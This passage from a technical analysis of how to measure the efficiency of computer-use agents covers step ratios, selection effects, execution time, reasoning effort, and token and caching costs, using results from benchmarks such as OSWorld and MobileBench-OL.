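A step ratio computed only on successful tasks can make a more capable agent look less efficient. Suppose a benchmark has five easy tasks and five hard ones. Agent A solves only the easy tasks, with a ratio of 1.2. Agent B has the same ratio on the easy tasks but also solves the hard ones with a ratio of 1.6, which raises its average above A's.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
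|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 5 of 5, ratio 1.2 | 5 of 5, ratio 1.2 |
| Hard tasks solved | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, ratio 1.6 |
| Step ratio on successes | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Step ratio on tasks both solved | 1.2 | 1.2 |

B matches A on every task A solves and solves five more, yet its average is worse. This is a selection effect, because each agent's average includes only the tasks it solved.

Reference steps measure a task's length, not its difficulty for an agent, so dividing by them doesn't solve the problem. Guan and colleagues found that people need 1.7 steps on average to resize table columns, but agents succeeded only 24.4% of the time. An agent that completes such a task after several attempts will have a high ratio, and one that fails will have no ratio.

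Their results also contain a real example of a selection effect. They compared each agent's time with the human's time on the tasks that agent solved. The human averaged 2.4 seconds on the tasks solved by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which passed 12.6% of all tasks, and 4.6 seconds on those solved by Gemini 3 Flash in its most successful configuration. The same person did all the tasks, but the weaker agent mostly solved the quick ones.

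The remedy is to compare two agents only on the tasks that both solved. If $C$ is the set of those tasks, the comparison is between

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{a_i^A}{h_i} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{a_i^B}{h_i}$$

In the example, both averages are 1.2, which is the right answer to the question of who is more direct on the same work.

This comparison leaves out the hard tasks that only B solved, so it has to appear alongside the success rates. The set of tasks both agents solved also shrinks as the weaker agent gets worse. On the long tasks in MobileBench-OL, any comparison with T3A would include at most one task. Each pair of agents has its own set, so A can beat B, and B can beat C, without A beating C. Using a single set for the whole leaderboard avoids that, but the set contains only tasks that even the weakest agent solved.

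Chance also affects which tasks are in the common set. Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks, giving it only screenshots. It passed 52.5% both times, but the outcome changed on 17.3% of the tasks. Repeating each task several times would make the set more stable.

A reader can't tell whether quitting or selection has influenced an average without knowing which attempts it includes. Cristescu and colleagues tested five agents on 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date, and 90 complex ones, such as preparing an expense report. They don't specify whether their step ratios include failed attempts. The figures below are for a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The agents marked "UiPath" use that company's framework with different planning models.

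| Agent | Simple: success | Simple: step ratio | Complex: success | Complex: step ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4% | 1.5 | 13.4% | 1.2 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 84.6% | 1.9 | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| UiPath, GPT-5 mini | 89.0% | 1.8 | 26.9% | 1.4 |
| UiPath, GPT-5 | 91.2% | 1.6 | 28.4% | 1.7 |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 73.5% | 3.3 | 11.9% | 2.1 |

Apart from Claude, the agents that completed more of the complex tasks had higher step ratios on them. This may be because the weaker agents stopped sooner, if the ratios include failed tasks, or because GPT-5 solved harder tasks, if they include only successes. Either effect could produce a ratio of 1.2 for an agent that fails 87% of the time, so that ratio is poor evidence of efficiency.

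The human figures in these ratios are also uncertain. The newcomers completed 97.9% of the simple tasks but only 61.2% of the complex ones, where a single mistake in more than 150 steps could spoil the result. Cristescu and colleagues consider their ratios consistent with OSWorld-Human, for which they cite a range of 1.4 to 2.7. The current version of OSWorld-Human gives 2.7 to 4.3, and its figures measure something different from theirs.

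### Ratios below 1

An agent can take fewer steps than a person without working better, probably most often because one of its steps does more. Chen and colleagues allow one action between consecutive screenshots in their human demonstrations, so tapping a search field, typing a query and pressing Enter takes three steps. The instructions that Wu and colleagues gave to M3A and T3A include a single action that does all three. On a task made up of searches, the ratio of agent steps to human steps could approach one third simply because of how the benchmark counts them.

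This also complicates comparisons between agents. On the ordinary tasks in MobileBench-OL, M3A had a ratio of 1.23 on its successes and UI-TARS-1.5 had 1.41. But M3A has the combined typing action, and it completed only 41% of those tasks, compared with 61% for UI-TARS-1.5. M3A's lower ratio could come from better navigation, from how its actions are counted as steps, or from the tasks it completed being easier.

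An agent can also get a ratio below 1 by taking a shorter route than the demonstration. If the demonstration took 7 steps to find customer service and the agent takes 4, the ratio is 0.57. Chen and colleagues told their annotators not to use suggestions that depend on a user's history or on recommendation algorithms, because these change from one run to the next, but an agent can still tap one when it appears. Programmatic shortcuts, covered in a later section, can lower the ratio much further.

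Some low ratios may come from a phone that still holds the results of an earlier attempt. If one agent has already saved the user's work address, the next may be able to skip several screens. Wu and colleagues therefore run 255 reset tasks after each round of testing, such as clearing a search history. An agent performs these resets, and human checks found that more than 90% worked. The failed resets leave some runs with a head start.

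A ratio above 1 can also be unavoidable. In one subset, Wu and colleagues introduce a disturbance with 20% probability at each step, such as a pop-up or an action that the phone ignores, but they don't adjust the number of reference steps. If every disturbance adds one step, even a perfect agent would have a ratio of at least 1.2. M3A's ratio on successes rose from 1.23 on the undisturbed tasks to 1.65, and UI-TARS-1.5's rose from 1.41 to 1.51.

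### Tasks solved within the human's steps

Another approach is to count the tasks that an agent solves within some multiple of the reference steps. For a multiple $k$, the share is

$$E_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i \le k\,h_i]$$

where the last term is 1 if the agent stayed within the limit and 0 otherwise. Every task stays in the denominator, so an agent gains nothing by quitting and loses nothing by solving an extra hard task slowly. In the earlier example, A and B both get 50% at $k = 1.5$. At $k = 2$, A still gets 50% and B gets 100%.

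Guan and colleagues report this measure for seven models on 2,910 tasks covering 97 kinds of web control, including menus, date pickers and sliders. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to set the payment status and currency filters for the invoices only, then apply them. The human demonstrations average 2.7 steps, and agents may take up to 20.

Most models ran in four modes. In accessibility-tree mode, the agent sees the tree and a screenshot. In Set-of-Marks mode, it sees a screenshot with numbered labels instead. In pixel mode, it sees only the plain screenshot and must give coordinates. These three modes allow one action per step. The fourth, Browser-Use, is a separate framework with more information about the page, and each of its steps is a turn of up to four actions.

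| Model and mode | Passed | Within human steps | Within twice human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Browser-Use | 95.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, accessibility tree | 89.6% | 74.7% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, pixels | 85.4% | 65.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4, accessibility tree | 81.5% | 56.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, accessibility tree | 79.1% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, pixels | 48.9% | 19.0% | 28.2% |

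Gemini 3 Flash passed the most tasks with Browser-Use, but it solved only 56.1% in no more steps than the human took. Guan and colleagues warn that even this figure is optimistic, because it compares the agent's turns with the person's individual actions. The comparison is fairer with the accessibility tree, where Gemini solved 74.7% of the tasks within the human's step count, or 83% of those it passed.

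Of the two GPT-5.4 models, the larger passed slightly more tasks with the accessibility tree, but the smaller had a success rate 12.5 points higher when counting only tasks solved in no more steps than the human took. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the percentages are dated.

The threshold is strict on short tasks. One extra step raises the ratio to 2 if the person needed one step, and to 1.5 if the person needed two. This helps explain why Gemini's Browser-Use result rises by 29 points when the limit doubles. The measure also treats a run just over the limit the same as one where the agent wanders for 20 steps, so the distribution of ratios is worth reporting too. The median ratio was 1.0 in the accessibility-tree and Set-of-Marks modes. GPT-5 mini in pixel mode had a mean ratio of 3.6, and a tenth of its ratios were 9 or higher.

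A harder set of 912 tasks, which took humans 5.2 steps on average, leaves more room for detours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 65.4% of these in pixel mode and solved 34.1% in no more steps than the human took.

### Where the extra steps go

Many of the wasted steps are repetitions. Abhyankar and colleagues examined GTA1, an agent in which a large model chooses the next action and a small one finds its coordinates on the screen. On a task to make Bing the default search engine, GTA1 used all 100 allowed steps, 72 of them in ten loops. In the longest loop, the large model kept choosing to click in the list of search engines, and the small model kept giving coordinates near the browser's tabs.

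Loops like this accounted for 66% of the steps in attempts that failed after more than 50 steps. GTA1 recovered from 54% of the loops, changed its approach after 37%, and was still stuck at the step limit in the remaining 9%. These figures come from one agent on a sample of 39 OSWorld tasks, but Guan and colleagues found that 55.8% of 8,864 failed runs by five models ended in a loop. They regard the loop as a symptom, often of an agent being unable to set a slider precisely or keep a menu open.

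The input the harness gives the model can also change the step count. Abhyankar and colleagues ran another agent, Agent S2, on one task from each of nine applications. With screenshots alone, it took 49 steps on the task in GIMP, an image editor. Adding the accessibility tree reduced this to 17, and adding numbered labels as well reduced it to 12. On the Calc task, adding the tree raised the count from 14 to the limit of 50, and adding the labels then reduced it to 10. One task per application is too few to tell which input is best.

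A step ratio calculated only on successful attempts leaves out the steps an agent spends looping before it fails, although the user still waits and pays for them. Reporting the mean steps of failed attempts separately would show this waste without letting an agent improve its efficiency score by giving up.

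## Execution time and why it does not follow from step counts

Users care how long an agent takes, and step counts are a poor guide to that. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at xhigh effort and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort both scored 91.6% on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. Both averaged 127 seconds and about 20 actions per task. But Astra sent its actions in an average of 7.1 turns of about 18 seconds each, while Gemini used 16.6 turns of about 8 seconds each.

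### Turns and time per turn

Task time is the number of turns multiplied by the average time per turn. If turn $j$ spends $m_j$ seconds on the model, $a_j$ on actions and $w_j$ on waiting, an attempt with $n$ turns takes

$$T = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (m_j + a_j + w_j) = n\,\bar{t}$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average time per turn. Model time includes the network, any queue at the provider, reading the prompt and writing the reply. Action time covers the clicks and typing and the capture of the next screenshot. Waiting means pauses that let an application catch up, whether the harness inserts them or the agent asks for them.

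The spreadsheet log in the first section had 6 turns averaging 7.5 seconds. The hypothetical rival that wrote a script took only 2 turns, but they averaged 35 seconds, so it finished 25 seconds later.

Model time has two parts of its own. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey, separate the time to the first token, $f$, from the average time for each token after that, $d$. A reply of $g$ tokens then takes

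$$m = f + (g-1)\,d$$

A long prompt mainly raises $f$, because the model has to process it before generating any output. More reasoning raises $g$. If $f$ is 5 seconds and $d$ is 0.02 seconds, a 100-token reply takes 7 seconds and a 1,000-token reply takes 25 seconds.

An agent that does more work in each turn therefore reduces time by less than it reduces turns. *GraphPilot* (2026) describes a phone agent that usually plans a whole task in one model query. It averaged 1.03 queries per task, compared with 4.54 for both AutoDroid and an agent from the Mind2Web project. It used 77% fewer queries than either agent, but took 67% less time than AutoDroid and 70% less than the Mind2Web agent. AutoDroid was also about 11% faster than the Mind2Web agent with the same number of queries.

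### Where Agent S2 and GTA1 spent their time

Abhyankar and colleagues timed two agents from 2025 on a sample of 39 OSWorld tasks. Agent S2 used GPT-4.1 to plan each action and then check whether it had worked. GTA1 used OpenAI's o3 model to generate four candidate plans in parallel and then to choose one. In both agents, a smaller model turned the plan into screen coordinates. A step here is one full round of this process.

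| Stage | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection | 33.6% | none |
| Judging | none | 22.5% |
| Finding coordinates | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Retrieving notes on similar tasks | 3.1% | none |
| Taking screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Carrying out actions | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Calls to the large models took most of the time. Carrying out the clicks and typing ten times faster would have saved Agent S2 about 1.5% of its total time.

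One of the tasks was to create a user account with access to a single folder. Agent S2 completed it in 50 steps and just over 40 minutes. GTA1 took 54 steps but almost twice as long. Abhyankar and colleagues attribute the difference to GTA1's parallel planning and repeated judging. Generating four plans at once doesn't take four times as long as generating one, but the judge can't start until the slowest plan is finished. GTA1 also retries a planning call up to three times if it doesn't produce a valid action.

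Later steps in an attempt also took up to three times as long as early ones because the history in each prompt kept growing. Reading that history took more of the planning, reflection and judging time than writing the replies. In slides on the same study, Abhyankar and colleagues report a median of 10,000 to 15,000 uncached prompt tokens, which works out to 20 to 30 seconds per step.

As a result, total time grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose the time per step rises steadily from 10 seconds at the first step to 30 at the fiftieth. All 50 steps take 1,000 seconds, but the first 25 take about 372. Ten wasted steps at the start would take 118 seconds and ten at the end would take 282, although both add the same amount to a step ratio. GTA1's longest loop on the Bing task from the previous section lasted 18 steps and 27 minutes, an average of 90 seconds per step.

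Better input can reduce the number of steps and still make a task take longer. Generating an accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on how many elements the window contained, and the tree added up to 10,000 tokens to the prompt. If a tree adds 10 seconds to a 25-second step, it has to eliminate more than 29% of the steps for the task to finish sooner. In the nine-application test from the previous section, adding the tree made most tasks slower.

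These percentages describe older agents that called a large model several times per step. Abhyankar and colleagues expect caching to cut the time spent processing prompts, which would make generating replies the main delay. Model calls and harness processing still take most of the time in newer agents. They accounted for 85% of task time when Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort.

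### Why times from different papers don't compare

Execution time depends on the hardware. Abhyankar and colleagues ran their small coordinate-finding models on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. *cua-speedrun* uses L40S GPUs for the models it hosts itself, and *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests models in live games, uses L20Y GPUs. The same model with the same prompts would probably take a different amount of time on each.

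Researchers have less control over models they reach through a provider, because response times also depend on the network and the provider's load. In *The World Won't Wait*, the median response time of GPT-6.1-sol ranged from 5 to 31 seconds depending on the type of game. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed had a low median, but in Mario one response in twenty took 13.64 seconds or longer. Such a model would look much faster in a paper that reports medians than in one that reports means.

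Benchmarks also add their own delays. OSWorld's software pauses for two seconds after every action request so that the application can respond. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 2.52 seconds from requesting a click to receiving the next screenshot, so the pause accounted for about 80% of the delay. Over 50 requests, the pauses add 100 seconds regardless of which model is used.

Papers also define time differently. *WARC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of short web tasks, adds up the time of the agent's actions and converts the total into tasks per minute. Fifteen actions of 2.5 seconds each come to 37.5 seconds, or 1.6 tasks per minute. Bai and colleagues define end-to-end time as the time from the start of the task to success or failure, which could be considerably longer for the same run.

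Dong and colleagues argue that no calculation can remove the effect of physical speed, so they want benchmarks to publish the hardware and computing limits along with the times. The other approach is to run every agent on the same setup.

### One setup and one clock

Aggarwal and colleagues built *cua-speedrun* to measure execution time. Every task runs on the same kind of virtual machine from one cloud provider, with the agent in a separate container. Timing runs from the instruction to the end of the attempt, so it excludes the time spent loading the model and waiting for a free machine.

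The software divides the total time into environment time and agent time, so that delays from a slow desktop can be told apart from delays from a slow model. Environment time runs from when each request reaches the virtual machine until the screenshot is ready, and includes any pause the agent asked for. Agent time is the rest, which is mostly model calls.

Aggarwal and colleagues also removed causes of delay unrelated to the agent's ability. Three reviewers went through OSWorld's 369 tasks and kept the 295 that all three agreed didn't depend on live public websites, which can change or block access. The study's 50 tasks came from these 295.

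In tests of the keyboard and mouse software, 11 of 94 kinds of input failed on a commonly used setup. That setup could type ">" when the agent sent "<". One harness for Gemini scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down. Bugs like these can add turns that look like the model's mistakes.

Five runs of GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 89.5 seconds per task, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds between runs. Times for individual tasks varied more. In one run on a spreadsheet of movie titles, Astra entered formulas for successive rows and finished in 7 turns and 97 seconds. In another, it filled the whole range with one formula and finished in 2 turns and 40 seconds, which is 71% fewer turns and 59% less time.

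### When less reasoning takes longer

Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview at three reasoning effort settings on the 50 OSWorld tasks and found that tasks took longer at lower effort, even though lower effort should make each reply faster. The averages per task include failed attempts, and a turn here is any model response, with or without an action.

| Effort | Partial score | Tokens written | Turns | Time | Time per turn |
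|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6% | 1,598 | 56.0 | 492 s | 8.8 s |
| Medium | 57.6% | 4,125 | 32.5 | 268 s | 8.2 s |
| High | 59.6% | 5,167 | 37.9 | 337 s | 8.9 s |

At medium effort, the model wrote over four times as many tokens per turn as at low effort, but its turns were no slower. Other delays, such as built-in pauses and reading prompts, must have taken up most of each turn. The difference in total time therefore came from the number of turns. At low effort, the agent kept repeating actions that had failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it.

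The low setting also failed far more tasks. The averages don't show how much of the 492 seconds came from failed attempts, or whether the low setting was slower on the tasks it could do.

A comparison on OSWorld 2.0 avoids this problem by including only tasks that a model completed at every effort setting. On five such tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1,291 seconds at low effort, 1,364 at medium and 3,024 at high. On 13 such tasks, GPT-6 Astra took 792, 753, 817 and 1,132 seconds from low to xhigh. When a model can complete a task at both a lower and a higher setting, extra reasoning mostly adds time. It can save time when it keeps an agent from acting without making progress, as it seems to have done for the older Gemini model.

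### When a faster computer slows the agent

Aggarwal and colleagues also built a version of their software without the pauses. It prepares screenshots in the background and returns one as soon as the action is done, within 2 to 28 milliseconds. They ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times with each version.

| Average per task | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls and harness | 75.7 s | 93.9 s |
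| Pauses the agent asked for | 1.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Other environment time | 12.68 s | 0.34 s |
| Total time | 89.5 s | 99.0 s |
| Turns with actions | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Individual actions | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Partial score | 90.8% | 90.4% |

If the agent had behaved the same way on both versions, the fast version would have taken about 77 seconds. It took 99 because the screenshots often showed the application before it had reacted. In one case, the agent opened the Save As dialog, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later. The dialog had probably appeared almost immediately, but the agent needed another model call to see it.

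This is unlikely to be chance, since even the quickest of the five fast runs took longer than the slowest standard run. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training, which hasn't prepared them for computers that respond at different speeds. An agent that learned to wait a tenth of a second in the right places might keep most of the 12 seconds saved. The study tested only one configuration this way, so other models may do better.

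### One action at a time

Batching actions reduces the number of model calls, and Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much time that saves. They ran GPT-6 Astra at xhigh effort, first as usual and then with a rule requiring a new screenshot after every action. The software rejected any request that contained more than one action.

| | Batched | One action per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Partial score | 91.6% | 91.6% |
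| Time | 127 s | 183 s |
| Turns with actions | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| Individual actions | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Tokens written | 2,060 | 2,559 |

The restricted agent performed fewer actions and still took 44% longer, so a ranking by actions would put the slower version first. A ranking by turns would get the order right but exaggerate the gap, because the restricted agent took 2.3 times as many turns but each was shorter, at about 11 seconds compared with 18.

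Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave less consistent results. At maximum effort, batching cut its time from 606 to 444 seconds. At high effort, its time rose from 305 to 358 seconds with batching, even though the agent used fewer turns, actions and tokens. The two versions differed less than Astra's did, since the restricted Kimi could still put several actions into one block of code, but the counts don't explain why the restricted version was faster at high effort.

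### Agents and human experts

*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on 113 tasks in image editing, office software, data visualization and an unfamiliar text editor. Every agent could take up to 30 steps. The table shows the average time and success rate on the long tasks, which combine several functions of a program.

| | GIMP: time | GIMP: success | LibreOffice: time | LibreOffice: success |
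|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL-8B | 139 s | 0% | 136 s | 0% |
| CoAct-1 | 1,260 s | 0% | 1,104 s | 8% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 998 s | 6% | 1,231 s | 8% |
| OSExpert's own agent | 32 s | 33% | 29 s | 29% |
| Human expert | 18 s | not given | 25 s | not given |

Liu and colleagues describe the existing agents as 5 to 50 times slower than the experts, but their averages for the six groups of tasks give ratios from about 3 to 71. Every agent had the same limit of 30 steps, so time per step must account for much of the spread between agents. In GIMP, CoAct-1 took 1,260 seconds on average, which means at least 42 seconds per step.

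The human reference was demanding because the experts were co-authors who had spent over two hours learning each program, designed the tasks themselves and practiced them. The agents' times mostly measure how long they took to fail, which depends on the step limit, as step ratios do.

OSExpert's agent explores each program in advance, saves the procedures that work and records those that don't. If a new task needs a procedure that failed, the agent stops early. With this check, its average time in GIMP was 32 seconds, compared with 84 without it. The lower average combines fast successes with fast refusals, although a user may well prefer a quick refusal to a long failure. It also excludes the time spent on exploration, which covered 721 states in GIMP.

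Newer agents have closed much of the time gap with people on other tasks, and are sometimes faster. Astra's 89.5 seconds at low effort compares with a published human time of 112 seconds for the original OSWorld. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Aggarwal and colleagues measured an average of 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes, for Astra at high effort. *OSWorld 2.0* reports a median of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person, which is about six times as long. However, Astra left some of the work undone, with a partial score of 75%, and the two figures come from slightly different sets of tasks.

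### When the screen doesn't wait

On most benchmarks, a slow agent can still get full marks because nothing important on the screen changes while the model runs. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested agents on screens that do change. In one task, the agent has to click a notification before it disappears. When the screen was paused during the model call, success stayed at 96% however short the deadline was, but on a live screen it fell as the deadline shortened.

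They also show that two failures with the same response time can have different causes. In two attempts, the agent clicked 400 milliseconds after the screenshot and missed the notification. In the first, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click, so delivering the click faster might have helped. In the second, the notification had vanished before the agent committed to the click, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed a newer one.

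In another task, the agent has to click a moving balloon. Chen and Wang had the agent update the balloon's position from a newer screenshot just before clicking. Success rose from 0% to 100%, with no change in response time.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 web and game tasks, such as bidding in a live auction, under different clock settings. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both at high effort, each completed 70% of the tasks when the clock was paused during model calls, but 14% and 24% respectively in real time. People did much better than the agents on the games but worse on the web tasks, possibly because they needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules.

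For controls that soon disappear, Dong and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on seconds. If a control stays available for $R$ rounds of observing and acting, and the agent uses it on round $r$, the score is

$$S = \frac{R - r + 1}{R}$$

An agent that clicks on the second of five opportunities scores 0.8, and one that misses them all scores 0. This lets evaluators compare decisions across machines, but a user with a deadline still needs to know the time in seconds.

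### Changes in provider speed

Using a standard virtual machine doesn't control the speed of a model that an outside provider runs. Aggarwal and colleagues note that their times reflect the provider's conditions during the test, and the provider can change those conditions afterwards.

Aggarwal and colleagues' results for GLM-5V Turbo show how large unexplained differences in execution time can be. The model averaged 752 seconds per OSWorld task with its thinking mode off and 359 with it on, though both versions used about 18 turns and wrote between 8,100 and 8,600 tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, the model was slower with thinking on, at 2,642 seconds compared with 1,979 with it off, again with almost equal turns and tokens. A change in the provider's speed between runs could produce this pattern, but the researchers don't identify the cause.

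One way around the problem is to assume that every model generates tokens at the same speed. Aggarwal and colleagues recalculated each model's time as environment time plus one second for every 100 tokens it generated. In the original measurements, Claude Opus 5 at low effort took 86 seconds and Astra at low effort took 90. After the recalculation, Astra was faster because it generated fewer tokens.

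However, this estimate comes to only about 30 seconds for Astra, a third of the measured time, because it leaves out network delays, queues and the time spent reading prompts. Tang and colleagues use a similar clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens written. On it, Opus completed 30% of their tasks and Gemini 34%, well below the 70% they reached with the clock paused. Slow providers therefore can't fully explain why success drops when tasks run in real time, but this clock also adds no time for reading prompts, however long they are.

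The choice of tasks also makes the times uncertain. Aggarwal and colleagues selected their 50 OSWorld tasks to reproduce the scores from the larger set of 295, not the times. For models they had not used in the selection, the mean time on the 50 tasks differed from the mean on all 295 by an average of 31 seconds. The four-second gap between Opus and Astra is therefore much too small to tell which model would be faster on the full set.

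Anyone choosing between two agents can reduce these problems by alternating between them on the same tasks during the same period, then repeating the test at another time of day. If a different agent is faster the second time, the provider's load may affect execution time more than the difference between the agents does.

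## Tokens and money

In the spreadsheet log from the first section, the agent wrote 1,000 tokens and read 46,100. It read so many because the harness resent the earlier history with every call. On a long task this repetition makes up most of the input, and the token count grows much faster than the number of turns.

### How input grows

Suppose the instruction and tool descriptions take $b$ tokens, each turn adds $s$ tokens (mostly a screenshot), and the harness keeps everything. Turn $k$ then reads $b + ks$ tokens, and $n$ turns read

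$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(b + ks) = nb + s\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

With the log's values of $b = 2{,}000$ and $s = 1{,}500$, a ten-turn run uses 102,500 input tokens and a thirty-turn run uses 757,500, or 7.4 times as many for three times the turns. For the log's six turns, the formula gives 43,500. The true total is 2,600 higher because the harness also sent the agent's own replies back to it.

The second term contains $n^2$, so it soon dominates. At thirty turns, the fixed prompt accounts for only 8% of the input. Unnecessary turns are therefore expensive on long tasks. An agent reads 355,000 tokens in a twenty-turn run, and adding ten unnecessary turns more than doubles that.

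### Caching and shorter histories

Caching leaves the number of tokens unchanged but makes the repeated ones cheaper. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, compared the bills of the coding agent Claude Code with Anthropic's price list. The bills were consistent with a price of 1.25 times the ordinary input rate for writing a token to the cache and 0.1 times the ordinary rate for reading it back.

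In the ideal case, the provider writes each token to the cache once and reads it back on every later turn. Thirty turns then write 47,000 tokens and read back 710,500. At those rates they cost as much as

$$1.25 \times 47{,}000 + 0.1 \times 710{,}500 = 129{,}800$$

ordinary input tokens, or 83% less than without caching. The cost still grows with the square of the number of turns, only from a lower base. In runs of 25 turns or more, reading the cache costs more in total than writing it.

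The ideal case also requires the cache to last between turns. The rates above are for a five-minute cache, so waiting longer than that for a video to render may mean paying for the agent's whole history again.

A harness can also send less. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest two ways to do this: a sliding window, which keeps only the last few turns, and compression, which replaces old turns with a shorter record. A window of $w$ turns reads

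$$nb + s\left[\frac{w(w+1)}{2} + (n-w)\,w\right]$$

tokens when $n \ge w$, so input grows in proportion to the number of turns. But whenever the window drops its oldest screen, everything after the fixed prompt changes, so the cache no longer matches and the harness pays the full rate for every screen in the window.

The table compares three harnesses with the same $b$ and $s$. The last column gives the cost of the input with caching, measured in ordinary input tokens.

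| What the harness keeps | Read in 10 turns | Read in 30 turns | Cost of 30 turns with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 102,500 | 757,500 | 129,800 |
| Last three screens | 60,500 | 190,500 | 138,800 |
| Current screen and a 100-token summary of each older turn | 39,500 | 148,500 | 61,000 |

Over thirty turns, the window uses 75% fewer input tokens than the full history but costs 7% more. It becomes cheaper only in runs longer than 34 turns. A harness could keep more of the cache by dropping old screens ten at a time instead of one per turn.

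Compression has the lowest cost in the table, which leaves out the cost of producing the summaries. In the harness that Gong and colleagues built for closed models such as GPT-5.1, a separate call compares the screenshots from before and after each action and writes a summary. Reading two more screenshots per turn would add 90,000 tokens over thirty turns, making compression more expensive than a cached full history. An agent that includes the summary in its ordinary reply avoids the extra call.

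Abhyankar and colleagues also warn that a window may leave out information the agent needs later. Reopening a page to find a figure the window no longer holds takes extra turns, which add to the token cost.

### What GTA1 cost

Abhyankar and colleagues report that GTA1 cost an average of $2.43 per task on their sample of 39 OSWorld tasks, but their breakdown of the totals gives a higher figure. They attribute 87% of the cost to planning, 13% to judging and less than 1% to finding coordinates.

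| Stage | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input cost | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 87.34 million | 10.29 million | $174.69 | $82.35 |
| Judging | 17.94 million | 1.59 million | $35.89 | $12.76 |
| Finding coordinates | 3.77 million | 0.02 million | $1.13 | $0.01 |
| Total | 109.05 million | 11.90 million | $211.71 | $95.12 |

The input and output cost columns add up to about $307, or $7.87 per task for 39 tasks. The published average is lower and almost exactly matches the output column alone, which totals $95.12, or $2.44 per task, with planning making up 87%. The published average therefore appears to leave out input, which was 69% of the total cost. With input included, planning accounts for 84%.

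Planning costs so much because each of GTA1's four parallel planning calls includes the accumulated history. With retries, one judging call can follow 4 to 12 planning calls. The 18-step loop on the Bing task, described earlier, cost $8.47, more than the average for a whole task.

The breakdown prices all of a model's input at one rate, with no discount for caching. If 90% of the planning and judging input had come from a cache at a tenth of the price, the average cost would have been about $3.50, and output would have made up 70% of it. Whether input or output is the larger expense therefore depends heavily on caching.

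### What benchmarks count

In VenusBench-Mobile, Gong and colleagues count only output. If an agent writes $o_{i,t}$ tokens at step $t$ of task $i$ and takes $T_i$ steps, their two measures are total tokens and tokens per step:

$$\mathrm{TT} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} o_{i,t} \qquad \mathrm{PT} = \frac{\mathrm{TT}}{\sum_i T_i}$$

They chose to measure tokens rather than running time because token counts don't depend on the hardware, and they argue that output tokens directly reflect what a provider charges. GTA1 is a counterexample, because output tokens made up less than a third of its bill.

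The last column below is derived by dividing total tokens by tokens per step and by the 149 main tasks.

| Agent | Success rate | Output tokens per step | Total output tokens | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 26.9% | 54.6 | 167,500 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 36.9% | 86.3 | 259,700 | 20 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 12.8% | 102.9 | 601,600 | 39 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 6.7% | 146.5 | 373,700 | 17 |
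| UI-Venus-72B | 15.4% | 153.2 | 850,000 | 37 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 with GUI-Owl-7B | 12.1% | 438.7 | 1,640,000 | 25 |

Gong and colleagues call GPT-5.1 the most efficient of the closed models and suggest that it encodes images or compresses its input unusually well. Neither can explain the result, because the measure doesn't count input tokens.

The figure of 54.6 is also suspiciously low. At each step, GPT-5.1 writes a reason for its next action, the action in a structured format, and then a summary of what happened, which the prompt asks it to keep under 100 words. A 75-word summary alone would take about 100 tokens. UI-Venus-72B, which finds the coordinates, adds a few more. The count therefore probably omits some of these outputs, and Gong and colleagues don't specify which model's tokens it covers. Adding 100 tokens per step would raise GPT-5.1's count to the level of UI-Venus-72B working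 alone.

They also don't specify whether the count includes hidden reasoning, which can be much longer than the visible reply. As a result, counts may not be comparable even between models from one provider. Weinberger and Hozez found that the output count in Claude Code appeared to include reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5 but not for Claude Haiku 4.5. As they raised Haiku's reasoning effort, the reported output stayed at about 780 tokens per run, while the part of the bill that they couldn't account for with their price formula rose from 11.0% to 18.3%.

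The output counts are more useful for comparing agents that run the same open model. Mobile-Agent-v3 puts GUI-Owl-7B in a framework of several cooperating agents. The framework raised the model's success rate from 6.7% to 12.1% but used 4.4 times as many output tokens. MAI-UI-8B, a single model of similar size, did slightly better than the framework with 63% fewer tokens.

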